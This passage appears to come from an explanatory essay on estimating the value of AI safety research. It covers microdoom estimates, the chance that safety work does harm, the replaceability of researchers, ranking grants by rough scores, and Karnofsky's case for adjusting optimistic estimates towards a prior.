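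Hazem suggested a simple correction that assumes a 90 percent chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. That lowers the expected cut only from 10 to 8 percent. With a 40 percent chance of harm, the expected cut would be 2 percent. Dickens doubted that adjusting the inputs would help much, and thought it more important for a researcher to understand how past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. The possibility of harm also undermines the idea that sceptical inputs give a minimum value for a safety career, since the true minimum could be negative.

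Work that someone else would have done soon deserves credit only for the time it saves. Suppose one team develops a method that would remove 2 percentage points of risk if it were ready before the dangerous period, and a second team would have found it a year later. If the dangerous period has a 10 percent chance of beginning during that year, the first team's work removes 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 microdooms instead of 20,000.

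Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI safety. Hazem notes that applications to one training programme grow by 80 percent a year while the number of safety researchers grows by 25 percent, and takes this as a sign that new researchers are not fully replaceable. It could equally mean that more people are competing for each job each year. Which interpretation is right depends on how many of the applicants could do the work well.

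### Ranking grants with rough scores

Rough scores can still help a funder choose between grants, because some errors that make absolute estimates badly wrong don't change the ranking. If a funder overestimates the removable risk tenfold, every grant's score is ten times too high, but the order stays the same. Writing out the inputs also helps people see what they disagree about, as in the comparison between the microdoom model and Hazem's calculation.

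In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative values of nine large grants. This method doesn't require knowing how much risk any grant removed. Sempere considers it suitable for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but recommends modelling how each grant would have its effect before making important decisions.

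Caution seems justified, because the researchers often disagreed with themselves. Five of the researchers gave ranges for five of the grants under two methods of estimation. Each range was supposed to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, but in 9 of the 25 cases a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap.

Scores for AI safety also go out of date quickly. In a reply to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel points out that a line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and that an election can greatly change the value of a group that works with one political party. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on trials that took eight years from start to publication.

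Critics of the microdoom model objected that it overstates what individual researchers achieve. They argued that most papers have little influence, that others would have appeared later anyway, and that the effect of research usually fades soon after publication. The first point means that a typical researcher achieves far less than the average, but it doesn't lower the average itself, which already includes the rare successes. The other two points would lower the average.

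Another reply cited a 2011 argument by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell. He argued that when a calculation is rough, a very high score is more likely than a modest score to contain a large error, so evaluators should adjust it towards what they expected beforehand. Suppose a funder expected a career to avert about 0.1 microdooms, give or take a factor of ten, and a calculation gives 50, give or take a factor of a hundred. Weighting the two by their precision on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.35 microdooms.

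The funder's prior expectation is also a guess, and a different guess would change the answer. But Karnofsky reported that GiveWell tended to find more unwarranted optimism the more closely it examined an estimate. GiveWell could discover this because it worked on problems such as malaria, where evaluators can count deaths. Evaluators of alignment research have no comparable way to find out how optimistic they have been.
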